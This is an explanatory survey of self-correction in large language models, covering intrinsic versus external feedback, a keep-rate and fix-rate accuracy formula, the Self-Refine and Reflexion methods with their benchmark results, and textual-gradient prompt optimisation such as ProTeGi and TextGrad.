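# Self-correction in language models that lack the relevant knowledge

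## What self-correction is, and what it means for a model to lack a fact

In research on large language models, self-correction is any procedure in which a model revises its own earlier output. A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word, and it answers a question by making such predictions one after another. The first answer often contains mistakes, so researchers have tried to make models review their work as people can. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona described how people find an initial solution, get feedback on it by reflection or from elsewhere, and revise it until it is right.

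Self-correction in language models usually has three stages. A model answers, the same model or another source gives feedback on the answer, and the model answers again given that feedback. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes methods that skip the written feedback and directly ask the model for a better answer.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each guest she invites to a party, because a quarter of them will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining twelve by 0.75, so it discounted for the absences twice and got 9 bags and $18. When it was told to review this answer and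 find problems, its criticism was muddled (it withdrew the 0.75 figure, which the problem states), but its new calculation came to 12 bags and $24. Asked next for an improved answer, it gave $24, which is correct.

The same three prompts can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 instead of 30 and changed the answer to $37.50.

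### Where the feedback comes from

Both examples are cases of intrinsic self-correction, in which the model receives no information from outside itself, whether from tools, search results, labels, people or other models. External feedback is information about an answer that comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a retrieved passage or a grade. The distinction matters because, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, a gain that depends on external feedback does not show that a model can find and fix its own mistakes.

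Outside information can enter the same loop of answering, receiving criticism and revising. If a teacher had written "You have counted the absent friends twice" under the first gift-bag answer, the model would still have revised its answer, but the teacher would have done the hardest part, finding the error. A search engine can play a similar role for questions of fact. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair if the model may search while revising but not while writing its first answer, since the search might have improved the first answer just as well.

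An oracle label is a kind of external feedback. It is the known correct answer, which an experimenter uses during the trial to tell the model whether to revise or stop. In the earlier examples, the experimenter's program would compare $18 with the answer key and tell the model to revise. It would stop the model at Terry's $75, so the model couldn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Even feedback that says only "wrong" gives the model information. A model with no idea of someone's birthday could guess a different date on each attempt until the program stopped it at the right one. Kamoi and colleagues class such experiments as unrealistic, because someone who already has the answers has little need of the model.

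### What a model has stored

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model retains of its training text. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the test for this knowledge as whether a model can retrieve facts from its parameters without an external knowledge base. A question asked under those conditions is called closed-book, and one that comes with a passage containing the answer is called open-book.

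A model can have trained on the sentence that answers a question and still fail to answer it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of nanochat, a family of small language models, with and without an answer passage from their own training data. Accuracy without the passage rose with model size. Every model did much better with the passage, though the relative benefit shrank as the models grew.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

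A little-known person's birthday makes a good test case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so all three answers are wrong, but each wrong date could have several causes.

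In the simplest case, the model never stored the birthday, which is called an encoding failure. Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as arbitrary facts, meaning that they can't be inferred from patterns in the rest of the data, such as a person's name, job or home town. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. When the model reconsiders the question, it uses the same weights, so a revised date is only another guess. A model can work out some other missing facts, such as a capital city's continent, from what it has stored. For a birthday, the most that intrinsic revision can properly do is withdraw the guess. Declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", is called abstention.

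Alternatively, the model may have the date in its weights but fail to recall it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) illustrate this kind of recall failure in *Physics of Language Models* with Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. A model may complete the memorised sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town, yet be unable to answer when asked which city he was born in.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test separately whether a model has encoded a fact and whether it knows it. They give the model the text that leads up to a fact on a Wikipedia page and set it two tasks, completing the sentence and answering a question about the fact. The model responds eight times to each task. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one task are right. It counts as known if the model meets the same threshold on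 each of four ordinary questions asked without the surrounding text, two running from subject to object and two in reverse. The test measures only behaviour, so a model that fails the encoding tasks could still have the fact somewhere in its weights.

A second look has a real chance of correcting a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues compare such a failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which further effort sometimes brings to mind. They found that thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, recovers a substantial share of the stored facts that the model otherwise fails to produce. They use "recall failure" only for encoded facts that the model still fails to produce after thinking. In the plainer sense, the term covers any failure to produce a stored fact when asked.

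The model may also have made a reasoning error. For example, it might correctly recall a remark that someone was born two days after Christmas, but then work out the date as 26 December. As in the gift-bag problem, the text already contains everything needed for the right answer, so counting again could correct the mistake. Misreading the question belongs in this category too, because the model can reread it.

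Finally, the answer may be right and the format wrong. A model that writes "27 December" when the prompt asked for digits may lose the point if the grader compares strings of characters. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Qwen3.5-9B was asked which company won a contest to have its advertisement shown free during the Super Bowl. The model replied in a full sentence, and the grader, which accepted only "Death Wish Coffee", marked it wrong. An 18-word instruction to use the supplied text and return the shortest possible answer raised the model's score on that set of questions by 66.2 points. Without the instruction, the right answer had already appeared somewhere in 96.1% of the model's responses. Revision can easily repair this kind of error if the model has been told what format to use.

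Answer format can also distort measurements of knowledge. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, suspected that graders were rejecting correct facts because of how models worded them. When they restricted Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to one accepted form of each name, its score on general knowledge questions rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. The restriction may also have helped the model guess by ruling out inadmissible names, so some of the rise may not reflect knowledge it already had.

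Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, sorted by hand a sample of wrong answers that nearly 60 models gave to Chinese university exam questions. They attributed 47.7% to gaps in subject knowledge, 39.8% to misunderstanding, and the rest to faulty reasoning, factual inaccuracies and wrong format. These proportions come from one kind of exam. A person reading a wrong answer also cannot tell whether the model never stored the fact or failed to recall it, so the 47.7% probably includes both. The difference matters for the remedy because Jin and colleagues found that skills which models distilled from their own experience could not supply missing facts, whereas outside information did.

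### Counting what a revision changes

After a revision, an answer has gone from wrong to right, gone from right to wrong, or stayed as it was. Let A be the first accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right before revising. The keep rate k is the share of correct answers that survive the revision, and the fix rate r is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes correct. The right answers at the end come either from the pool that was right already or from the pool that was wrong, so

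new accuracy = A·k + (1 − A)·r.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula, calling the keep rate the "confidence level" and the fix rate the "critique score". A follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), applies the formula over repeated rounds, assuming both rates stay constant.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two sets of counts that show how intrinsic self-correction works in Llama models. The counts come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

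| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| First accuracy (A) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Keep rate (k) | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| Fix rate (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| New accuracy | 43.0% | 88.2% |

For the smaller model, the formula gives 0.174 × 0.809 + 0.826 × 0.350 = 0.430, a gain of more than 25 points. For the larger one, it gives 0.893 × 0.946 + 0.107 × 0.350 = 0.882, a loss of about one point. Both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger model kept a much higher share of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell because most of its initial answers were correct, so it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

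Zhang's set-up probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers, so part of the large gain would be recovery from that poor start. The first accuracy here was 17.4%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on GSM8K for the slightly older Llama-3-8B.

Rearranging the formula shows that revision raises accuracy only if A is below r / (r + 1 − k). At the rates in the table, this break-even point is about 65% for the smaller model on GSM8K and about 87% for the larger model on BoolQ, where that model started at 89%.

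The fix rate averages over errors with different causes, including missing facts. A model might have stored half the birthdays on a list and guess at the rest. If its revisions replace each wrong guess with a random choice among the other 364 dates, the fix rate is 1/364, or less than 0.3%. Revision then avoids lowering accuracy only if it overturns at most one in 364 correct birthdays. Of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested, two kept their correct answers that reliably on GSM8K, at 99.9%, but none did on BoolQ or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The formula counts an abstention as still wrong, although a user may much prefer "I don't know" to a false date.

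### Why not the right answer first?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model, if it can correct itself, did not give the correct answer on its first attempt.

One reply is that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it. Kamoi and colleagues identify this as a hypothesis behind the simplest forms of self-correction. The difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them is called the generation-verification gap. Some tasks clearly have this gap. For example, it can be very hard to find values that make a long logical formula true, but it is easy to check proposed values by substituting them into the formula. On problems of this type, Stav and colleagues found that intrinsic self-correction removed about two thirds of first-attempt errors, averaged over five models.

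Another reply is that the first attempt was not the model's best, perhaps because the prompt was vague or left little room for working through the problem. Huang and colleagues question how much this explains. They argue that if the first prompt was good, the first response should already be the best the model can give to it, and that asking for criticism only adds to the prompt, which may lead the model away from a right answer. Their experiments that withheld the correct answers mostly supported this argument for 2023 models.

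Neither reply is likely to help with the unknown birthday. A better prompt cannot retrieve a date that the weights do not contain, and the model cannot check a birthday by substituting it into a formula, so 15 June looks no more wrong than any other day. To reject it, the model would need either the true date or a weaker trace of it, enough to recognise the right day but not to produce it.

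## Self-Refine and Reflexion: how they work and what the first trials showed

Two methods from March 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, became the standard examples of self-correction. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites a single answer. In Reflexion, a model attempts a task, learns that it has failed, writes a note about what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights, so if the weights lack a fact, the model can only get it from the prompt or by a lucky guess.

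### Self-Refine

Aman Madaan and colleagues built Self-Refine out of three prompts for one model: a generation prompt for the first answer, a feedback prompt for the criticism and a refinement prompt for the new version. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. If M is the model, x the input, yₜ the version after t revisions and fₜ the criticism of that version, the loop is

y₀ = M(generation prompt, x)

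fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ).

The last line includes the history, so the model receives all its earlier versions and the criticism of them, which should help it avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the original trials, or earlier if the criticism contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. The model generates that signal itself, so stopping early depends on its own evaluation of its answer.

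Kamoi and colleagues reprint part of the feedback prompt for conversation. In one of its worked examples, a user wants to talk about Taylor Swift and the reply is that she "sounds like a good topic". The reply receives a score from one to three on each of ten qualities. It gets three for fluency and safety but only one for being informative, for a total of 17 out of 30. Given six such examples, the model scores its own replies the same way.

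Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also used Codex, a model for programming, on the code tasks. GPT-4's scores were as follows.

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | 32.4 |
| Writing text that includes a list of given words | 15.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
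| Making code easier to read | 27.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | 30.4 | 56.0 | 25.6 |
| Making a program run faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0.2 |

These scores measure different things. In mathematics, the score is the share of problems solved. For conversation, reviews and acronyms, it is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred that version. The 49-point gain in conversation therefore means that the judge preferred the revised reply about three times in four, not that half of the replies went from wrong to right.

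On mathematics, GPT-3.5 gained nothing and ChatGPT gained 0.2 points. GPT-4 had few errors left to fix, but the other two had many. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to tell whether a solution contained an error. An arithmetic mistake may affect one line of a solution that otherwise reads well, and for 94% of the problems ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points, so the models could repair some of the errors that they rarely noticed without help.

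Style and constraints are easier to judge. Kamoi and colleagues point out that checking a text for required words is so simple that the model is in much the same position as one with a reliable tool. A reader can also tell that a reply is dull from the conversation alone.

Some of the gains that look like self-correction came from giving the model the right instructions only after its first answer. Kamoi and colleagues found that the generation prompt for the conversation task asked for replies that were "not interesting" and "not very engaging", although the model was then prompted to mark replies down for those faults. In the task of turning positive reviews into negative ones, the generation prompt included examples that only toned a review down, from very positive to positive or from positive to neutral, while all the examples in the refinement prompt went from positive to negative.

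Newer models show larger gains in mathematics. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models by 5.3 points on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Telling the models to reason step by step raised it by 5.5 points, so the extra working alone, without the criticism, may explain the gain. Their largest gain, from 18.6% to 40.7%, was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. The starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a large part of that gain probably reflects a faulty first prompt or unreadable answers rather than scientific facts that the models recovered on a second look.

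None of Madaan and colleagues' seven tasks tested recall of stored facts. The input contained the material the model had to work with, such as a review, a program, a list of words or the numbers in a problem. Self-Refine's original results are therefore very little evidence of whether the method helps when a model doesn't know a fact, such as someone's birthday.

### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, designed their method for agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a drawer or searching Wikipedia, and reads the results. Reflexion has four parts:

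- The actor is the language model that attempts the task. Its record of actions and results is called a trajectory.
- The evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than "success" or "fail". It can be another use of a language model, a simple rule or a comparison with the correct answer.
- The reflection model, also a language model, reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes. It then writes a note on what went wrong and what to do next time.
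- The memory holds these notes, usually the latest one to three, and adds them to the actor's prompt on the next attempt.

The environment then resets and the actor starts again. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a score changes the network's weights, whereas in Reflexion it leads only to a written note. (Later methods use similar written criticism to edit the prompt itself.)

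One Reflexion example takes place in a simulated bedroom, where the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched six drawers before finding the mug on desk 1, next to a lamp. It picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp there, but nothing happened. Afterward it wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

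The actor had more information at the start of the second attempt than at the start of the first. No amount of training text could have supplied the lamp's location in this particular room. The actor found it by searching, and the note preserved that information after the reset.

### Household tasks

The bedroom is from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household simulations. Shinn and colleagues used 134 of its environments, with tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. The actor was GPT-3 prompted with ReAct, which has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions.

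The environment reported only whether the task was complete. To decide when to give up on an attempt, the experimenters tried two evaluators, neither of which needed an answer key. One was a language model that classified the attempt. The other was a rule that ended the attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions.

With the rule, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks over twelve rounds of learning. The comparison agent could also retry after a failure but wrote no notes, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. Shinn and colleagues put Reflexion's advantage at 22 percentage points. They attributed it partly to better searching, since an agent with notes on which cupboards it has checked can cover a room over several attempts.

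*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) recently repeated the experiment and found a much smaller advantage. It used the same number of ALFWorld environments, with GPT-4o-mini and up to six attempts. The agent solved 76.1% of tasks when it saw its notes before every retry and 74.6% when it never saw them. With notes, it solved 15 tasks that it had missed without them, but missed 13 that it had solved without them. The best result, 81.3%, came from hiding the notes at random before about a quarter of the retries. Bai and colleagues conclude that a note can help an agent use what it has learned but can also keep it from trying something else.

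Notes can also be false. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined the logs of an earlier Reflexion run with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 environments where the agent wrote at least one note, half or more of the later notes were close copies of earlier ones. The agent wrote 121 notes in those 16 environments and never named the object that the task was about. In one case it had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment restated the correct task at every reset.

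Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt; in the original runs, these had taken seven and eight attempts. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad notes were not its only problem. GPT-4o-mini, which kept its notes, named the right object in every environment but solved only the same two.

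### HotpotQA and the word "incorrect"

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shinn and colleagues tested three agents on 100 of them. One answered closed-book, another received the passages that contained the answer, and a third could search Wikipedia. After each attempt, a program reported whether the answer exactly matched the correct one, so the evaluator's signal was an oracle label in all three set-ups.

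| Model | With the passages: before | With the passages: after | With search: before | With search: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 60% | 77% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 71% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 80% | 39% | 51% |

The program used the correct answer to grade every attempt, though the model never read it. Shinn and colleagues nonetheless describe the gains with the passages as corrections made without access to that answer. Kamoi and colleagues class the HotpotQA results as unrealistic because of this grading, but accept the household and coding set-ups as fair uses of external feedback. Huang and colleagues later found that the gains from using correct answers this way turned into losses once they took the answers away.

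Because the label protects every correct answer, the keep rate k is 1 and the accuracy formula becomes

new accuracy = A + (1 − A)·r.

Accuracy can no longer fall, however poor the revisions are. Being told "incorrect" helps a model that is only guessing more when there are fewer possible answers. If a question has n possible answers and the model guesses a new one on each of m further attempts, its chance of reaching the right one is m/(n − 1). For a birthday with 365 possible dates and four retries, this is 4/364, or about 1.1%. For a question with two possible answers, a single retry is certain to succeed.

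The appendix to *Reflexion* contains such a question, which asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model first credited Craig with six bands and Doherty with seven, and answered Doherty. After being told that this was incorrect, it wrote that it would research both musicians, although it had no search tool. It then credited each of them with seven bands but concluded that Craig had been in more, which was correct. Its counts did not support that answer, but Craig was the only option left once Doherty had been marked incorrect.

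In another closed-book example, the model had to name a profession shared by the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster. It first answered "novelist and screenwriter", then "novelist", which was correct. The first answer already included the correct profession, and the label prompted the model to drop the one that did not apply to both men.

Search gave the agent a way to find facts it lacked. In one question, it had to name the role that an actor in the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent first looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who was not in the film, and answered with his role. On the second attempt it searched for Sam Kelly, who was in the film's cast list, and found the right character. Oddly, in the reflection that accompanies this example, the agent recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, the step that had led to the wrong answer.

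Another experiment suggests that written notes had some value. When the model had the supporting passages, notes on what had gone wrong raised accuracy by eight points more than just showing it the record of its latest attempt. Shinn and colleagues also report that agents without Reflexion never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt.

*VRL-Bench* contradicts that last finding, at least for a newer model. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five attempts at each of 100 HotpotQA questions and measured 36% accuracy on the first attempt. By the fifth, accuracy had risen to 50% when the agent retried without notes and to 49% when it always saw its reflections. Reflections were slightly ahead on the second, third and fourth attempts, but the final one-point difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier replication in *MAR* (2025) came closer to the original result, with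 32% for ReAct and 44% for Reflexion at the fifth attempt. Whether Reflexion improves on a plain retry seems to depend heavily on how well the plain retry does.

Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion on HotpotQA with and without external tools. Averaged over their models, Reflexion's accuracy was 11.2 points lower than that of an ordinary first answer when the models had no tools and 7.2 points higher when they had them.

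### Code and self-written tests

For programming, the model wrote its own tests, each giving an input and the output that a correct program should return. Shinn and colleagues asked the model for a varied set of tests with explanations, discarded any that were not valid code and kept up to six. They ran the model's program on these tests. If the program failed, the model wrote a reflection and tried again, and if it passed, the loop ended. They used the benchmark's hidden tests only after the loop, to check whether the final program was correct.

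On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% in a single attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. *MAR* reports a similar rise, from 81.7% to 89.4%, with one reflection and one retry. On 40 hard problems from the website LeetCode, Reflexion raised the score from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six. But on MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues traced the fall to false passes, in which a wrong program passes all the model's own tests. Of the programs that passed, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. A false pass ends the loop, so the model submits the faulty program without further revision.

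False passes alone can't explain the three-point fall below GPT-4's single attempts, because a wrong program that stays wrong doesn't change the score. Unless the fall was chance variation between runs, the loop must also have turned some correct programs into wrong ones. Faulty tests could cause this too. If they reject a correct program, the model might break it while trying to repair it, and a false pass could then let the broken version through. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider these false alarms less harmful than false passes because the model may identify the test as faulty and leave the program alone.

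Reflexion also tests the method with parts removed one at a time, using 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of these at the first attempt and 68% with the full method. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because it had no way to detect when a program was finished and kept making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems.

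Tests that a model writes for its own code provide partly external feedback. Running the program gives the model new information, such as an error message or an unexpected output, but the expected outputs come from the same model that wrote the program. If the model misunderstands what the function should do, or doesn't know a fact the function depends on, its tests may contain the same mistake as its code. For example, the same wrong unit conversion factor could appear in both, and the program would pass.

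Models also differ in how well they use feedback. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion.

### The failure on WebShop

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts, because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful.

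The Reflexion paper attributes the WebShop result to the task requiring more varied exploration than the others. An ALFWorld agent can see which objects and places are available. A WebShop agent has to think of search terms, and the shop's search engine may handle an ambiguous request badly. Searching Wikipedia is easier because queries can be less precise and the articles are more diverse. When an agent doesn't know what it should have searched for, it learns very little from a failed purchase.

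Bai and colleagues' results on WebShop are more mixed. They gave three newer models up to six attempts at each of 100 requests:

| Model | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |

The gain for GPT-5.4 nano is too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 25 points. In one example, though, an agent that simply retried reached a different product and succeeded on its second attempt, while the agent with reflections still had not succeeded by its sixth.

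### What the later attempts had that the first lacked

Of these trials, ALFWorld comes closest to showing an agent overcome a missing fact. The agent did not know where the lamp was at first, but it learned the location from the environment, and its written reflection only preserved what it had learned. Such notes can be useful for retaining facts, as long as they are true.

The HotpotQA results are harder to interpret. A model that answers correctly after being told its previous answer was wrong may have recalled the relevant fact, found it through a search, reasoned more carefully about a passage or ruled out a wrong guess. Shinn and colleagues did not sort their questions by whether the model had stored the relevant facts, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the gains. An accuracy gain in this set-up is therefore not evidence that reflection produced knowledge the model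 lacked.

| Loop | What the model received before trying again | Source | Could this supply a missing fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Its own criticism, with new instructions and examples | The same model, and the people who wrote the prompts | Only if the prompts contained it |
| Reflexion on ALFWorld | What it had seen in the room, and a sign that the attempt had failed | The environment, and a rule or a language model | Yes, by exploring |
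| Reflexion on HotpotQA, closed-book | The word "incorrect" | The correct answer | Only by ruling out guesses |
| Reflexion on HotpotQA, with passages | The word "incorrect" | The correct answer | The passages had already supplied it |
| Reflexion on HotpotQA, with search | The word "incorrect", and notes on earlier searches | The correct answer and Wikipedia | Yes, by searching, which the first attempt could also do |
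| Reflexion on code | Error messages and test results | Running the program on tests the model wrote | Yes, about what the program does, but not reliably about what it should do |
| Reflexion on WebShop | Notes on failed purchases and the products it had seen | The simulated shop | Yes, if it searched for the right thing |

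## Textual gradients: improving prompts and answers through written criticism

Reflexion writes its criticism in a note and leaves the original instructions unchanged. Other methods rewrite the instructions themselves, so that a lesson from a few mistakes applies to every later question. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients). It called the criticism a textual gradient, by analogy with the numerical gradient used to train neural networks. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from prompts to single answers, computer code and molecules.

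### From numbers to written criticism

To train a network, engineers calculate a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With θ for the weights, ŷ for the output, L for the loss and α for the size of the step, one round of training is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂θ

new θ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ.

The upper line applies the chain rule, working backward from the loss to the output and then to the weights. The lower line moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

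With textual gradients, θ is a prompt, and a language model supplies each term in words. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, break a round down as follows:

1. **Forward pass.** The model answers a training question x under the current prompt θ, which gives ŷ.
2. **Written loss.** A template combines the question, the answer and the correct answer into a short text. A language model can also write this evaluation.
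3. **Criticism of the output.** A model reads the evaluation and explains how the answer should change. This text takes the place of ∂L/∂ŷ.
4. **Criticism of the prompt.** A model reads the prompt, the answer and the criticism of the answer, and explains how the prompt should change. This text takes the place of ∂L/∂θ.
5. **Edit.** A model rewrites the prompt to follow that advice.
6. **Selection.** The experimenters try the new prompt on a validation set, a separate group of labelled questions, and keep it only if it scores better than the old one. Some versions skip this step.

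ProTeGi gets criticism of a prompt by showing a model the prompt and a few examples that came out wrong, then asking how the prompt could have caused the mistakes.

One example in the ProTeGi paper comes from Liar, a collection of public statements labeled by whether each is a lie. The starting prompt asked the model to determine from the context whether a statement was a lie (Yes) or not (No). In this example, a Republican senator from Texas had said that small businesses were going out of business in record numbers. The model answered No, but the label was Yes. The criticism was that the prompt did not account for the speaker's possible biases or agenda. The edited prompt asked whether the statement was true (Yes) or false (No), given the context, the sources and the speaker's potential biases.

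This edit has two faults. It swaps the meanings of Yes and No, so a model that judged every statement correctly would now get every label wrong. A validation set should expose that at once. The second fault is harder to repair. Judging the statement requires knowing how many small businesses were closing at the time, and neither the criticism nor the new prompt contains that figure. The label showed that the statement was false but not why, and the advice about bias can help only to the extent that bias predicts lying in this collection.

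### Choosing among many edits

Because a single edit can easily make a prompt worse, ProTeGi generates many edits and uses beam search to select among the resulting prompts. In each of six steps, it runs every current prompt on 64 training examples and samples groups of four errors. A language model writes four criticisms of each group, edits the prompt once for each criticism, and paraphrases each edited prompt twice. ProTeGi then tests eight randomly chosen new prompts for each current prompt and carries the best four forward.

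Testing every candidate on all the data would cost too much. ProTeGi therefore borrows from the theory of slot machines, or "bandits", in which a gambler must find the best machine in few pulls. The next prompt to test is the one with the highest value of

Q(p) + c·√(log t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has already faced, t is the round and c is a constant. The second term favours prompts with few tests behind them. With 50 tests per prompt, this rule raised the final score on Liar from 0.61 to 0.66, compared with testing all candidates equally. The score is F1, which combines how many of the model's Yes answers are right with how many of the true Yes cases it finds.

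Across four tasks (detecting lies, hate speech, sarcasm and attempts to break an AI system's rules), ProTeGi's F1 was on average 15.3% higher than the starting prompt's, but only 3.9% higher than that of a search that paraphrased the prompt and tested the results without any criticism. Trying different wordings could therefore achieve most of the gain. In a larger set of repeat runs on Liar, the lie-detection task, ProTeGi reached 64% accuracy and paraphrasing reached 62%. Scores on all four tasks peaked after about three steps.

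Pryzant and colleagues also found an edit that did not follow the criticism it was based on. The criticism was that indirect or sarcastic comments might mislead a hate-speech detector, but the new prompt was instead about language that targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics. They attribute this to the model's internal knowledge of the concept. Such an edit can put a definition stored in the model into the prompt, which might help with a recall failure.

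Under ordinary conditions, a small enough step against a numerical gradient lowers the loss, but no such theorem guarantees that editing a prompt in response to criticism will improve it. For this reason Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, consider a validation check essential. They also object that TextGrad criticises each input to a model without considering the others. In calculus, if y = a·b, the derivative of y with respect to a is b, so the right change to a depends on b. Similarly, if a model answers wrongly because a retrieved passage is false, a critic that sees the model's instruction but not the passage will attribute the error to the instruction. Wang and colleagues added the neighbouring inputs to the criticism and got better results than TextGrad on two collections of reasoning problems.

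### Improving a prompt with labelled examples

TextGrad is used for prompt optimisation and instance optimisation. Prompt optimisation edits a prompt so that it works for new questions, using the correct answers to training questions as a guide. Instance optimisation improves one answer to one question, usually with no correct answer available.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. Each run had twelve steps, each using three training examples and followed by a validation check. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects in a list, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words and from 72.9% to 81.1% on the school mathematics of GSM8K. The final mathematics prompt contained instructions to restate the problem, break it into small steps, check each calculation and use proper notation, but no mathematical facts. The gains also depended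 on external feedback in the form of labels and advice from a stronger model.

### Revising one answer without labels

The best-known test of the other use, revising answers, is on GPQA, the set of very hard science questions. GPT-4o first answered each question. A model was then prompted to act as a critical scientist, go through the reasoning and consider whether other options could be right. TextGrad used this criticism to revise the answer three times, then chose the final answer by majority vote over all the versions. Because the process used no labels, it is intrinsic self-correction, close in form to Self-Refine.

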